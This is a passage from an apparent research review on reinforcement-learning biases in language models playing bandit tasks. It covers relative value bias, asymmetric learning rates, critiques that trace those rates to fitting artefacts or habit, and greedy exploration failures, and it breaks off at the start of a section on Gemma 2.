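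One task used the same eight machines as the earlier study, with 15 rounds per pair instead of five. Another had machines that paid more than their partners in most rounds but less on average. For example, one machine paid 27 dollars four times out of five and 12 dollars otherwise, an average of 24, while its partner always paid 26. People sometimes prefer the machine that pays more often in such a pair, and so did the language models. Hayes and colleagues therefore defined a machine's relative value by how it compared with its partners in most rounds.

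The comparison prompt raised accuracy in the learning phase from 74.6 to 81.5 percent and lowered it in the transfer test from 77.1 to 73.4 percent. The exceptions were GPT-4, which was already near its ceiling in the learning phase and did not improve there, and Llama 2, whose transfer accuracy rose slightly.

Hayes and colleagues measured the bias by counting how often the models chose the machine with the higher relative value in the transfer test. They compared this rate with that of an ideal chooser, who picks that machine only when it also pays more. An asterisk marks a rate significantly above the ideal chooser's.

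| Task | Ideal (%) | Standard prompt (%) | Comparison prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses in euros | 62.5 | 64.3 | 77.6* |
| One point or nothing | 75.0 | 73.8 | 78.7* |
| 15 to 36 dollars | 62.5 | 72.1* | 92.6* |
| Pairs and triples | 96.9 | 81.1 | 93.6 |
| Frequent winners | 50.0 | 57.7* | 72.1* |

The bias was significant in two of the five tasks with the standard prompt and in four with the comparison prompt. The remaining task, with pairs and triples, contained no conflicting choices, so it could hardly have shown a bias. The measure can also miss a bias. In the task with 15 to 36 dollars, for example, ordinary pairs outnumber conflicting ones at every payoff difference, so random errors alone would pull the rate below the ideal.

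Hayes and colleagues ran gemma-7b, a Google model trained only to predict text, on a version of the dollar task. With the comparison prompt, it chose the machine with the higher relative value 91 percent of the time, so the bias does not require chat training. Its internal activations also changed with the prompt. With the standard prompt, the rate was 61 percent, just under the ideal 62.5, but gemma-7b had barely learned the task from that prompt. Random choice would score 50 percent, so the 61 percent figure is poor evidence for or against the bias under the standard prompt.

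GPT-4 had both the strongest relative value bias and the highest transfer accuracy, 84.7 percent. This is possible because a model can choose correctly on most pairs and still reliably choose wrong on those where relative and absolute value conflict. In a smaller version of the dollar task with two pairs, GPT-4 chose the 21-dollar machine over the 18-dollar one in one of 57 runs. About half of those runs used the standard prompt, so the bias appeared even when the prompt didn't spell out the comparisons.

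### Mixing absolute and relative reward

To explain choices like these, researchers change the reward before it enters the Rescorla-Wagner model. Bavard and colleagues proposed a mixture of absolute and relative reward for people, and Hayes and colleagues used a version of it for language models:

$$v(x) = (1-\omega)\,x^{\mathrm{ABS}} + \omega\,x^{\mathrm{REL}}$$

Here $x$ is a payout and $v(x)$ is the value that the learner gives it. Both components put the payout on a scale from 0 to 1:

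$$x^{\mathrm{ABS}} = \frac{x - \min_{\text{all}}}{\max_{\text{all}} - \min_{\text{all}}} \qquad x^{\mathrm{REL}} = \frac{x - \min_{\text{round}}}{\max_{\text{round}} - \min_{\text{round}}}$$

The absolute component uses the lowest and highest payouts seen so far in the whole task, and the relative component uses only those in the current round. In a round with two unequal payouts, the higher one always has a relative value of 1 and the lower one 0, whether they differ by one dollar or by fifty. The weight $\omega$ sets the balance between the two components, from purely absolute at 0 to purely relative at 1.

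Take the 18-dollar machine that beat a 15-dollar one and the 21-dollar machine that lost to a 24-dollar one. Ignoring random variation, payouts run from 15 to 36 dollars, a range of 21. The absolute values of the two machines are 3/21 and 6/21, and their relative values are 1 and 0. The mixture gives

$$v(18) = (1-\omega)\tfrac{3}{21} + \omega \qquad v(21) = (1-\omega)\tfrac{6}{21}$$

The learner prefers the worse machine when $\omega > (1-\omega)/7$, or $\omega > 0.125$. In general, it prefers a machine that won its pair to one that lost but pays $d$ dollars more when $\omega > d/(21+d)$. This threshold is 0.30 for a difference of 9 dollars and about 0.42 for 15. In the plain version, GPT-4 Turbo's choices were mostly wrong at 3 dollars and mostly right at 9 and 15, which would fit a weight between 0.125 and 0.30. With comparisons spelled out, Llama-2-70B was wrong even at 15 dollars, which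 would require a weight above 0.42.

The fitted weights in the larger study averaged 0.109 with the standard prompt and 0.257 with the comparison prompt. The preprint by Hayes and colleagues reported 0.131 and 0.264. The revision moves the standard average from just above the threshold to just below it, but this matters little because random variation widens the range of payouts to roughly 12 to 39 dollars, which lowers the threshold to 0.10. The averages also cover all five tasks, including the one with a single point at stake, where the fitted weight was not clearly above zero.

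Bavard and colleagues' human participants had higher weights, averaging 0.34 for people who saw only the outcome of their own choice and 0.58 for those who also saw the other outcome on half of the trials. The language models had lower weights even though they always saw both outcomes, so by this measure they relied on comparison less than people do. The two versions of the formula compute the relative part somewhat differently, so the weights are only roughly comparable.

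The formula is also only one way to describe the human data. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, suggest that people add a private reward for reaching a goal, such as picking the better option. In one data set, this account best fitted 45 percent of participants, while scaling by the range of rewards best fitted 52 percent. Hayes and colleagues set the goal account aside in their 2024 study because they assumed, without testing it, that language models have no goals of their own. With two machines, a bonus of 1 for the higher payout and 0 for the lower equals the formula's relative component, so choices in these tasks could hardly distinguish the two accounts.

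### Better within a pair, worse across pairs

The same formula explains why the comparison prompt helped in the learning phase and hurt in the transfer test. Relative coding stretches the difference between the two machines in a pair to the full length of the scale, which makes the better one easier to pick. It does this by discarding how much the pair pays overall, which is the information needed to choose between machines from different pairs. The table shows the effect at an inverse temperature of 10, once the expected values have settled.

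| Weight $\omega$ | Chooses $18 over $15 (same pair) | Chooses $21 over $18 (different pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 81% |
| 0.109 | 91% | 55% |
| 0.257 | 97% | 18% |

The same trade-off appears across individual people. In Bavard and colleagues' experiments, participants with higher weights learned the 10-cent pairs better, where absolute differences were small, but did worse in the transfer test. They also more often knew that the symbols came in fixed pairs and how many pairs there were. Relative coding is a reasonable shortcut for a subject who expects to meet only those pairs, but it lowers performance in the transfer test, which later pairs the symbols differently. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions may be rare outside the laboratory.

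### What unequal learning rates can explain

Confirmation bias can produce some of the same choices without any relative coding. In the task with one point or nothing, one pair won 10 and 40 percent of the time and the other 60 and 90 percent. Suppose a learner always picks the better machine of each pair and has the average fitted learning rates for the standard prompt, 0.488 for confirming outcomes and 0.155 for disconfirming ones. Wins count for more on the 40 percent machine, which it chooses, and losses count for more on the 60 percent machine, which it passes over. The expected value of the 40 percent machine settles at

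$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.488}{0.4 \times 0.488 + 0.6 \times 0.155} \approx 0.68$$

Swapping the two rates in the same calculation gives 0.32 for the 60 percent machine, so the learner would prefer the machine that wins less often. This was also the only task in which learning models with purely absolute rewards described the language models best. The average rates must overstate the effect in this task, since the language models showed no significant bias with the standard prompt.

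Unequal learning rates can have much less effect in the dollar task, because an 18-dollar machine never pays much more or less than 18. With the same two rates, the expected value of the 18-dollar machine would settle near 18.5 dollars and that of the 21-dollar machine near 20.5, so the better machine would still have the higher value. Accordingly, Hayes and colleagues found that a learning model with separate rates and absolute rewards reproduced part of the bias, but not its full size. Their method seems able to tell the two kinds of reward apart. When they tested it on data simulated from known learning models, it usually identified the right model, and most of its errors were choices of a simpler model with the correct kind of reward.

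### A trait or a response to the prompt

The bias appeared in several models and tasks, which suggests a general tendency. But changing the prompt could more than double the fitted weight or remove the bias. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed way of valuing rewards.

People show some of this sensitivity too. They rely more on relative value when they see both outcomes, and less when they have to estimate payoffs. The effect of the separate-lines version is harder to explain this way, because that version kept every payout in the prompt and in the same order. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's correct choices from 14 to 82 percent when the difference was 3 dollars, but changed almost nothing for Llama-2-70B.

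In the two rating versions, which used the same record, a model asked to rate its feelings gave relative scores, while a model asked to estimate payoffs in dollars then chose almost perfectly by absolute value. The model probably worked out each answer afresh from the record rather than storing one distorted value for each machine, and relied on which machine had won its pair when the prompt asked for an immediate choice. If so, relative value bias is a default that a line of instruction can override. People must choose from memory, and the comparison may already have shaped what they remember, which would explain why estimating payoffs helped them less.

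Newer models also value the same thing differently depending on how they are asked. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that ratings of single outcomes rose less and less steeply as the amounts grew, as human ratings do. When the models rated outcomes side by side, or with their earlier ratings in view, the ratings rose in proportion to the amounts. Comparison thus made the ratings track the amounts more closely, the opposite of its effect in the transfer tests. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, tended to choose the safer of two equally valuable gambles but set a higher price on the riskier one.

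Training may reduce this dependence on wording. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that order and framing affected how conversational models chose between gambles but had little effect on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their study did not include a transfer test, but the effect of estimating payoffs first suggests that reasoning models should show little relative value bias, at least when the prompt includes the payouts so that they can average them.

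## The case that the asymmetry is not a bias

To call the asymmetry a bias is to assume that it exists and that it makes the learner do worse. Researchers have questioned the first assumption by arguing that the asymmetry comes from the model fitted to the choices, and the second by arguing that it earns the learner more reward.

### Networks trained only for reward

To argue that the asymmetry is sensible, Schubert and colleagues trained small networks from scratch. The networks were transformers, like today's language models, but were never trained on text. On each visit, a network received its last choice, the reward that followed and a few numbers marking the time and the casino. Training ran for 5,000 episodes, each with new win probabilities for the machines, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After each episode, the training procedure adjusted the network's weights slightly to increase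 reward. Because the good machine was different every time, a network could not memorise it and had to learn how to find it. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning.

Schubert and colleagues then froze the weights, ran the networks on their three casino tasks, fitted the same learning models as for Claude, and found all three patterns. When the networks saw only their own outcomes, they seemed to learn more from positive errors, and the model with two learning rates received a probability of 0.99. The asymmetry reversed for the machine they had not chosen, and the whole pattern was stronger than Claude's. When the program dictated the choice, a single learning rate was enough (probability 0.85). The networks also outperformed both Claude and the human participants.

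The asymmetry can therefore arise without human writing to imitate or a gambling story to respond to. Schubert and colleagues also call asymmetric updating rational in these tasks, because earlier work showed that networks trained this way come close to the best possible strategy.

The discount factor that Schubert and colleagues used in training complicates that claim. They set it to 0.8, so a reward counts for 20 percent less with each visit that separates it from the decision. In the first task, four casinos alternate at random, so the next visit to the same casino is on average four visits away, and a reward at that distance counts for 0.8⁴ = 0.41 of its full value. Trying an unfamiliar machine is therefore worth less under the network's training target than it is to a player who wants the largest total.

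### When a biased learner earns more

In *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) set the learning rates of simulated learners and measured how much reward each combination earned. The learners chose between two machines and saw both outcomes on every trial. The simulations covered 45 pairs of win probabilities, games of up to 1,024 trials, and machines whose probabilities stayed fixed, swapped or drifted.

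When choices were noisy, learners with a confirmation bias earned more than unbiased ones in all these environments. The bias widens the gap between the learner's estimates of the two machines, so noise is less likely to lead the learner to choose the worse one. In one example, the better machine won 65 percent of the time and the worse one 35 percent. With learning rates of 0.35 for confirming outcomes and 0.15 for disconfirming ones, the learner overvalued the better machine, at about 0.8, and undervalued the worse one.

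Too much bias backfires, because the learner can talk itself into preferring the worse machine. For a learner that always picks the machine it values more, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz worked out when such a false belief can sustain itself. If the better machine wins with probability $p_+$ and the worse one with probability $p_-$, the confirming rate divided by the disconfirming rate has to exceed

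$$b_{\text{crit}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_+\,(1-p_-)}{p_-\,(1-p_+)}}$$

The limit is about 1.9 for machines that win 65 and 35 percent of the time, and about 2.4 for the pair in Claude's second task, which win 90 and 60 percent of the time. The rates that Hayes and colleagues fitted to four language models average 0.488 and 0.155, a ratio of about 3.1. A learner with those rates exceeds the limit for the second pair, although rates that large also make its values fluctuate enough that it drops a false belief fairly soon.

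When choices had no noise, the best learner was an unbiased one that averaged all the rewards it had seen, but it beat the biased learner by only about 0.2 percent. With noisy choices, the biased learner was ahead by 1.6 percent at an inverse temperature of 10 and by 5.5 percent at about 3.3, with its learning rates tuned to each level of noise. A language model at sampling temperature zero has no such noise, but a wider gap between values could still protect it from reacting to things unrelated to reward, such as the letters on the machines.

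The other condition is that the learner sees the outcomes of both machines. If it sees only the outcome of the machine it played, giving more weight to good outcomes helps when both machines win less than half the time and hurts when both win more than half the time. It hurts in the second case because estimated values cannot exceed the maximum reward, so overrating two good machines pushes their estimates closer together. The argument therefore gives no general support to the asymmetry in Claude's first and third tasks, which showed only the outcome of the machine played. People also don't adjust as this theory requires, since they show the same asymmetry whether rewards are scarce or plentiful.

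*Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* defends the asymmetry differently, arguing that prior beliefs help a learner interpret unclear outcomes. This defence can hardly apply to a prompt that states every payout as a number.

### An unbiased learner that looks biased

The learning rate of simple averaging, which performed best without noise, falls over time because each new outcome is a smaller share of everything seen so far. This matters for the other argument because Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, showed that such a learner looks biased when researchers fit it with constant learning rates.

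Godara's learner uses Bayesian inference. It starts by treating every win probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $s$ wins and $f$ losses on a machine, its average estimate of the win probability is

$$V = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

This is equivalent to a Rescorla-Wagner update with a learning rate of $1/(n+3)$, where $n$ is the number of outcomes already seen from that machine. The first outcome moves the estimate by a third of the prediction error, the second by a quarter, the third by a fifth and the twentieth by 1/22. At each step, the rate is the same for good and bad outcomes. Suppose a machine pays 1 or nothing, and the learner starts at 0.5. A win raises its estimate by a third of 0.5, to 0.67. A loss then lowers it by a quarter of 0.67, to 0.5, and another loss lowers it by a fifth of 0.5, to 0.4.

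Godara simulated such learners and fitted them with the usual model, which has separate but constant learning rates for good and bad outcomes. The fit showed both a positivity bias and a confirmation bias.

The reason is how often the learner switches machines. Suppose two machines each win half the time and the learner sees both outcomes. Under Godara's equations, the typical gap between the learner's two estimates after 24 rounds is about 0.13, all of it due to luck. A round in which the favourite loses and the other machine wins narrows the gap by only about 0.04, so the learner switches only after three or four such rounds in a row. With a constant rate of 0.3, the typical gap would be 0.30, but one such round would move it by 0.39, enough to make the learner switch.

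A model with a single constant learning rate poorly describes a learner whose rate falls over time. A high rate predicts too much switching later on, while a low rate predicts that the preference forms too slowly. A model with two constant rates fits better, because a high rate for confirming outcomes produces the early preference and a low rate for disconfirming outcomes explains why later losses hardly change it.

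Godara also refitted Palminteri and colleagues' human data from the experiment in which participants saw both outcomes. The table gives average scores per participant, and lower is better in both columns.

| Learning model | Parameters | Misfit (negative log-likelihood) | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, falling rate | 1 | 9.48 | 22.13 |
| One constant rate | 2 | 9.12 | 24.59 |
| Confirming and disconfirming rates | 3 | 6.89 | 23.31 |
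| Four constant rates | 5 | 6.14 | 28.17 |

The Bayesian model has the best BIC and described most participants best. But it fits the choices worst, and ranks first only because it has a single parameter. The scores imply a penalty of about 3.2 points per parameter, which is the BIC penalty for 24 choices. Over a longer series, the penalty grows slowly while differences in fit add up, so the ranking could easily reverse. Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian, and suggests that they may combine some bias with falling learning rates.

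### Habit as a rival explanation

A tendency to repeat choices whatever their outcome, which psychologists call perseveration, can produce the same false asymmetry. To model it, researchers give each option a choice trace $C$ that starts at 0. After every choice, the trace of the chosen option moves towards 1 by a fraction $\tau$ of the remaining distance, and the trace of the other option moves towards 0 by the same fraction. The traces then enter the choice rule alongside the expected values:

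$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\beta\,(V(a)-V(b)) - \varphi\,(C(a)-C(b))\right]}$$

The parameter $\varphi$ sets the strength of the habit. With $\tau$ at 0.3 and $\varphi$ at 1.5, a subject who has picked the same machine three times has a trace of 0.66 for it and will pick it again 73 percent of the time, even if both machines have the same expected value. Some of those repeats follow a loss, and a researcher who fits a learning model without a habit term will mistake them for weak learning.

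In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) simulated learners with equal learning rates and a habit of repeating choices, and fitting the usual model produced an asymmetry. They then ran a web experiment with 143 people. The usual model showed the bias here too, but it vanished when the model included a habit that built up over many choices. A habit based only on the most recent choice did not remove it, which may be why earlier checks had missed the problem. In the data of Palminteri and colleagues, the positivity bias also vanished and the confirmation bias shrank considerably. In another data set, where people had learned more from bad outcomes, the asymmetry remained.

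Stefano Palminteri replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which reanalysed nine experiments with 363 people. Adding gradual perseveration to the model reduced the bias, but it remained significant in most of the experiments and when all nine were analysed together.

In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) simulated habitual learners with equal learning rates and fitted them with a model that included both learning asymmetry and habit. The fits still showed a small false bias in nearly every experiment. Prior assumptions that pull the habit parameter towards zero made the bias larger. Without those priors, it disappeared only after about 7,000 trials, while most experiments have a few hundred.

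They therefore compared the bias in ten human experiments with the false bias they would expect from habit alone. The observed bias was significantly larger in five experiments when they measured it as the difference between the two rates, and in four when they divided that difference by the sum of the rates. Across all ten, it was significant by both measures. The human experiment behind Claude's first task passed both tests, and the two closest to its other tasks passed one each. Part of the human asymmetry therefore looks real, but at around 0.1 it is smaller than the original fits suggested. The argument among psychologists has since moved on to the adaptive value of each process, which Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) compare in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*.

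Vidal-Perez and colleagues also undermined evidence that seemed independent of the model fitting. Optimistic people tend to settle on one of two equally good symbols, but simulated habitual learners do too.

Schubert and colleagues did not fit a habit term or a falling learning rate to Claude or to their networks. Claude's first task also had only 96 choices per run. The gap between Claude's two learning rates, 0.77, is far larger than the gap that remains in people. But the cause cannot be identified from the size alone, because a subject with a strong tendency to repeat its choices would also produce a large gap.

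### The reversal and the effect of agency

The stronger evidence for human-like learning was that the asymmetry reversed for the machine not chosen and disappeared when someone else played. But the reversal does not distinguish between the accounts. A habitual subject ignores a win on the other machine just as it ignores a loss on the one it chose, and when a model without habit is fitted to its choices, both look like weak learning from disconfirming outcomes. Sugawara and Katahira's simulated learners showed this pattern even though their four true learning rates were equal, and Godara's falling-rate learners showed it too.

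The effect of agency is harder to judge. Habit could plausibly explain it without the subject feeling any agency, but this is a conjecture, and Sugawara and Katahira did not simulate a task with another player. A subject builds up a habit only from its own choices. In Claude's task, the other player used both machines equally often, so the other player's losses were not concentrated on the machine Claude kept choosing. The fitted model would therefore have no run of unexplained repeats to account for after those losses.

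Godara's analysis of falling rates covers only tasks that show both outcomes and leave every choice to the subject, but the trained networks provide a hint about forced choices. They appeared to weigh good and bad outcomes differently after their own choices and equally after forced ones. A system trained purely for reward has no obvious reason to do this, because a payout is equally informative whoever pulled the lever. Either the asymmetry helps the networks in some way that depends on choosing freely, or the fit creates the difference.

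### What the trained networks can show

Schubert and colleagues argue that asymmetric updating is rational because their networks are close to Bayes-optimal and update asymmetrically. But Godara's Bayesian learner updates symmetrically at every step, and the same kind of fit still gives it asymmetric learning rates. If the networks are close to Bayesian, the fit should give them asymmetric rates whether or not they update asymmetrically, so their success is not evidence that asymmetry is useful. Evidence that the networks are close to optimal is therefore also a reason to doubt that their fitted learning rates describe how they learn.

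This does not prove that the networks learn symmetrically. Their short-sighted training target may have pushed them away from the ideal, and one cannot infer a learning rule from a high score. Still, the positivity bias in the tasks that showed only one outcome is suspicious, because the networks trained on win probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, where favouring good outcomes should hurt about as often as it helps.

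Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz avoid this problem in their simulations by setting the learning rates directly. Their biased learner beat a competitor with a falling rate whenever choices were noisy. Godara's explanation for the success of biased learners in such studies, that the unbiased competitors had constant rates, therefore cannot be complete. Asymmetry can be a good strategy for a noisy chooser that sees both outcomes, but the fitted rates cannot settle whether Claude or the trained networks use it.

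### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Godara proposes adding a new machine at the end of the task. Suppose the subject has come to favour one of two machines that both win half the time. A falling-rate learner will value the favoured machine at close to 0.5. A learner with the language models' average learning rates will value it at about 0.76 if it keeps choosing that machine. If the new machine wins 65 percent of the time, the falling-rate learner should switch to it and the other learner should stay. The subject has to learn about the new machine separately, probably by watching someone else play, because free choices could inflate its value in the same way. Even then, a subject might stay out of habit.

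The design by Vidal-Perez and colleagues controls for habit. It has four machines, two good ones with an average payout of 2 and two poor ones with an average of 1. At each average, one machine's payouts vary twice as much as the other's. During learning, each good machine appears with a poor one, and the subject sees both outcomes. Afterwards the subject chooses between the two good machines and between the two poor ones, without feedback. A learner with a confirmation bias gives extra weight to the best results of the machines it usually picks and the worst results of those it passes over. It should therefore prefer the more variable good machine and the steadier poor one. With the language models' average learning rates, it would value the more variable good machine at roughly 2.5 and the steadier one at roughly 2.2. A learner with equal rates should be indifferent, with or without a habit,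 because it will have chosen both good machines about equally often.

This design would suit language models because it has the same two parts as the transfer tests that Hayes and colleagues gave them. Relative value bias should not affect the results, since each good machine beats its partner in about 81 percent of rounds.

Researchers can also reorder the list of past plays in a text prompt, a test that is hard to run on people. Godara's learner depends only on the number of wins and losses, so the order should make no difference to it. A learner with constant learning rates would value an option less after a win followed by three losses than after three losses followed by a win.

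| Account | New 65% machine against the old favourite | Two good machines, one more variable | Same outcomes, new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real asymmetry, constant rates | Stays with the old one | Prefers the variable one | Choice can change |
| Equal, falling rates | Takes the new one | No preference | Same choice |
| Equal, constant rates plus habit | Pulled towards the old one | No preference | Choice can change |

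Godara applied the new-machine test only to fitted models of human behaviour, and Vidal-Perez and colleagues tried their design only on simulated learners. Schubert and colleagues leave to later work tasks where asymmetric updating lowers the reward. Such tasks would test the argument that the asymmetry is a good strategy. If a language model still updated asymmetrically in them, that argument would be hard to defend, but experimenters would still have to rule out habit as the explanation.

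## The case that models follow simple greedy rules

A subject might stay with one machine after a loss out of habit, but a subject that follows the greedy rule also stays, as long as its machine has the best average reward so far. If language models choose this way, much of what looks like biased learning may be a failure to explore. The main evidence is that models often drop the best option early and don't come back to it.

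### Five buttons and 32 prompts

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a task with five buttons. One button paid out 60 percent of the time and the other four 40 percent. The models saw only the outcome of the button they pressed, usually for 100 rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed 32 prompts by combining five choices:

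- a story about buttons or one about online advertisements
- a neutral description or a hint to balance exploring and exploiting
- the raw list of past rounds or a summary with each button's count and average
- a single answer or a probability for each button
- a bare answer or written reasoning first

GPT-4 was slow and expensive, so most prompts got only ten runs of 100 rounds each. Total reward is too noisy at that scale to distinguish good strategies from bad ones. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB and Thompson sampling, even though it had stopped choosing the best button in half of its runs.

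Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted two kinds of failure that show up sooner. In a suffix failure, the model never presses the best button in the second half of the run. In a uniform-like failure, it keeps pressing all the buttons about equally often and never settles on the better ones. They measured the second kind by

$$K \cdot \min_a f_a$$

where $K$ is the number of buttons and $f_a$ is the fraction of rounds spent on button $a$. This is 0 if the model never presses one of the buttons and 1 if it presses all of them equally often. The table gives results for the three standard rules and for GPT-4 with four of the prompts.

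| Chooser | Suffix failures | Evenness (0 to 1) | Rounds on the button with the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt plus summary | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, giving probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

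In a longer test of the basic prompt, with 20 runs of 500 rounds, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in more than 60 percent of runs. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout. Asking GPT-4 for probabilities kept it from abandoning the best button, but it then spread its choices too evenly.

Only the combination of a hint, a summary and written reasoning avoided both failures. Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated this setup in 40 runs of 200 rounds and found suffix failures in 3 percent, compared with 12 percent when they replaced the summary with the raw list. They conclude that the summary is essential. It plausibly helps, but the evidence is a difference between about one failed run and about five.

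### Why a greedy chooser gets stuck

Suppose a greedy chooser presses each of the five buttons once. The best button pays nothing with probability 0.4. The chance that at least one of the other four pays is one minus the chance that all four fail. The two events are independent, so the probability of both is

$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.6^4) \approx 0.35$$

From then on, the best button has an average of zero. A button that has given a reward once keeps an average above zero no matter how often it fails later. The greedy rule will therefore never choose the best button again, however long the game lasts. Choosing a 40 percent button instead of the 60 percent one yields 0.2 fewer rewards per round on average, or 100 fewer over 500 rounds.

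The simulated greedy rule failed in 48 percent of runs, so this route explains most of its failures but not all. The rule can also fail when the best button gives rewards at first and then misses several times in a row, which pulls its average below the level another button maintains. UCB avoids getting stuck because its uncertainty bonus for a neglected button grows until it tries that button again.

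A greedy rule fails less often when the options differ more. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran an easier task, with one button that gave a reward 75 percent of the time and three that did so 25 percent of the time. The same calculation gives a greedy failure rate of 0.25 × (1 − 0.75³), or about 14 percent. With most prompts, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures on this task while mostly choosing the button with the best average. A model can thus look competent on an easy bandit task without exploring much.

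### Giving up on an option without being greedy

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had to work out each button's average itself. It failed about as often as the greedy rule, but it chose the button with the best average in only 52 percent of rounds. It was doing something cruder than the greedy rule, which always picks that button. When the prompt listed the averages, GPT-4 became almost perfectly greedy, choosing the best average in 99 percent of rounds, and the suffix failures remained.

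Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested this calculation separately by giving models a raw record for five options and asking which had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose wrongly, and their errors tended to increase with longer records and closer averages. GPT-5-mini always chose correctly. The early failures therefore reflected both poor exploration and mistakes in calculating averages, though newer models have largely stopped making those mistakes, at least in tasks of this size.

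Krishnamurthy and colleagues reject the idea that GPT-4 simply follows the greedy rule on hard tasks. They also showed that single choices are a poor guide to strategy, because UCB can look greedy depending on the histories it is given. It picked the option with the best average 84 percent of the time when the histories came from random choices, but only 55 percent of the time when they came from Thompson sampling.

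### Starting with the first option

When two options are equally good, a subject can get stuck on one without losing any reward. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) told DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 that they were space explorers choosing between Planet X and Planet Y. Each visit yielded 100 gold coins or nothing. In one condition, both planets yielded coins 25 percent of the time, and in the other, X did so 75 percent of the time and Y 25 percent. Each model played 200 runs of 100 trials at each of four sampling settings.

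The models almost always visited X first. With equal planets and the strictest sampling setting, they then spent at least 80 percent of their visits on one planet in 90 to 97 percent of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3 percent of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9 percent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models persistently choose one planet because they amplify the effect of option order. The persistence is clear, but option order explains less of it than their conclusion suggests. Averaged over runs, planet X received about 61 percent of Gemini's visits, 55 percent of GPT-4.1's and half of DeepSeek's, so many runs that started on X must have settled on Y.

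A simple rule comes close to these figures. Suppose a chooser starts with X, switches after every loss until one planet pays, and then stays there for good. It would settle on X in

$$\frac{0.25}{1 - 0.75^2} \approx 57\%$$

of runs. It would switch three times per run on average, or after about 4 percent of its 75 losses. This is the greedy rule with ties broken by switching, because the planet that has paid has an average above zero and the other does not. The match is imperfect. After the opening trials, such a chooser should keep to one planet in nearly every run, but DeepSeek and Gemini did so in about two thirds of runs and GPT-4.1 in 33 to 43 percent.

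In the unequal condition, planet X was both the better option and the one the models tended to try first. They chose it 95 to 98 percent of the time at the strictest setting, but a program that always answered X would have scored 100 percent. Without a version in which Y is better, the result can't distinguish learning from a preference for the first option.

Raising the sampling temperature had little effect on most of the results. The main exception was Gemini at a temperature of 2.0 with unequal planets. It switched after 51 percent of losses and 32 percent of wins, and its total reward fell from 74 to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2 percent of the total and could directly account for a loss of about two rewards. Most of the drop must have come from random switching, which is as likely to leave a good planet as a bad one.

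Other studies found that position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in the prompt, varies widely. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended hotels in the second to fifth places only 2 to 4 percentage points less often than the first, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first place by about 26 points. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports little position bias in most models choosing from 48 songs in random order. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' answers shifted towards the front of the list as the number of options grew, and a test with reversed numbering suggested that the order mattered more than the labels.

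People also favour items at the top of a list, such as search results, so position bias alone doesn't distinguish models from people. In a bandit task, even a slight preference can have a lasting effect, because it determines which option gets the first chance to give a reward.

### A fitted parameter at its limit

Wang and colleagues attribute the rigid play to low learning rates and nearly deterministic choice. They fitted a Rescorla-Wagner model with one learning rate and limited the inverse temperature to between 0 and 5. With equal planets, the learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22, and the inverse temperatures were between 4.998 and 4.999. Estimates this close to the upper limit show only that the data favour values at least that high. On a similar reward scale of 0 to 1, Hayes and colleagues estimated an inverse temperature of about 20 for their language models.

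Suppose a language model has settled on a planet that gives a reward 25 percent of the time, so it values that planet at about 0.25 and the other at its starting value of zero. The softmax rule predicts that the model will stay with its planet 78 percent of the time if the inverse temperature is 5, and 99 percent of the time if it is 20. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after about 3 percent of losses, which would require an inverse temperature of about 14. The fitted model therefore predicts far more switching than the language models showed.

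The limit may also have pushed the learning rates down. With a rate of 0.5, three losses in a row would cut the planet's value from 0.25 to 0.03, and the capped model would then predict an almost even choice. This model can account for long repetition only if a low rate keeps the value up through a losing streak. A habit term could also explain the repetition. In their results, Wang and colleagues say that the ceiling reflects genuine determinism, but they later acknowledge that it could come from a misspecified model and suggest adding perseveration. Their records of choices are good evidence of rigidity, but the fitted parameters are weak evidence of its cause.

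### Stating the right rule and not following it

A model might explore too little because it doesn't know how to explore. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma 2, a family of Google models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the main task, a model chose among 10 or 20 coloured buttons over 50 rounds, and each button's payout varied randomly around an unknown average.

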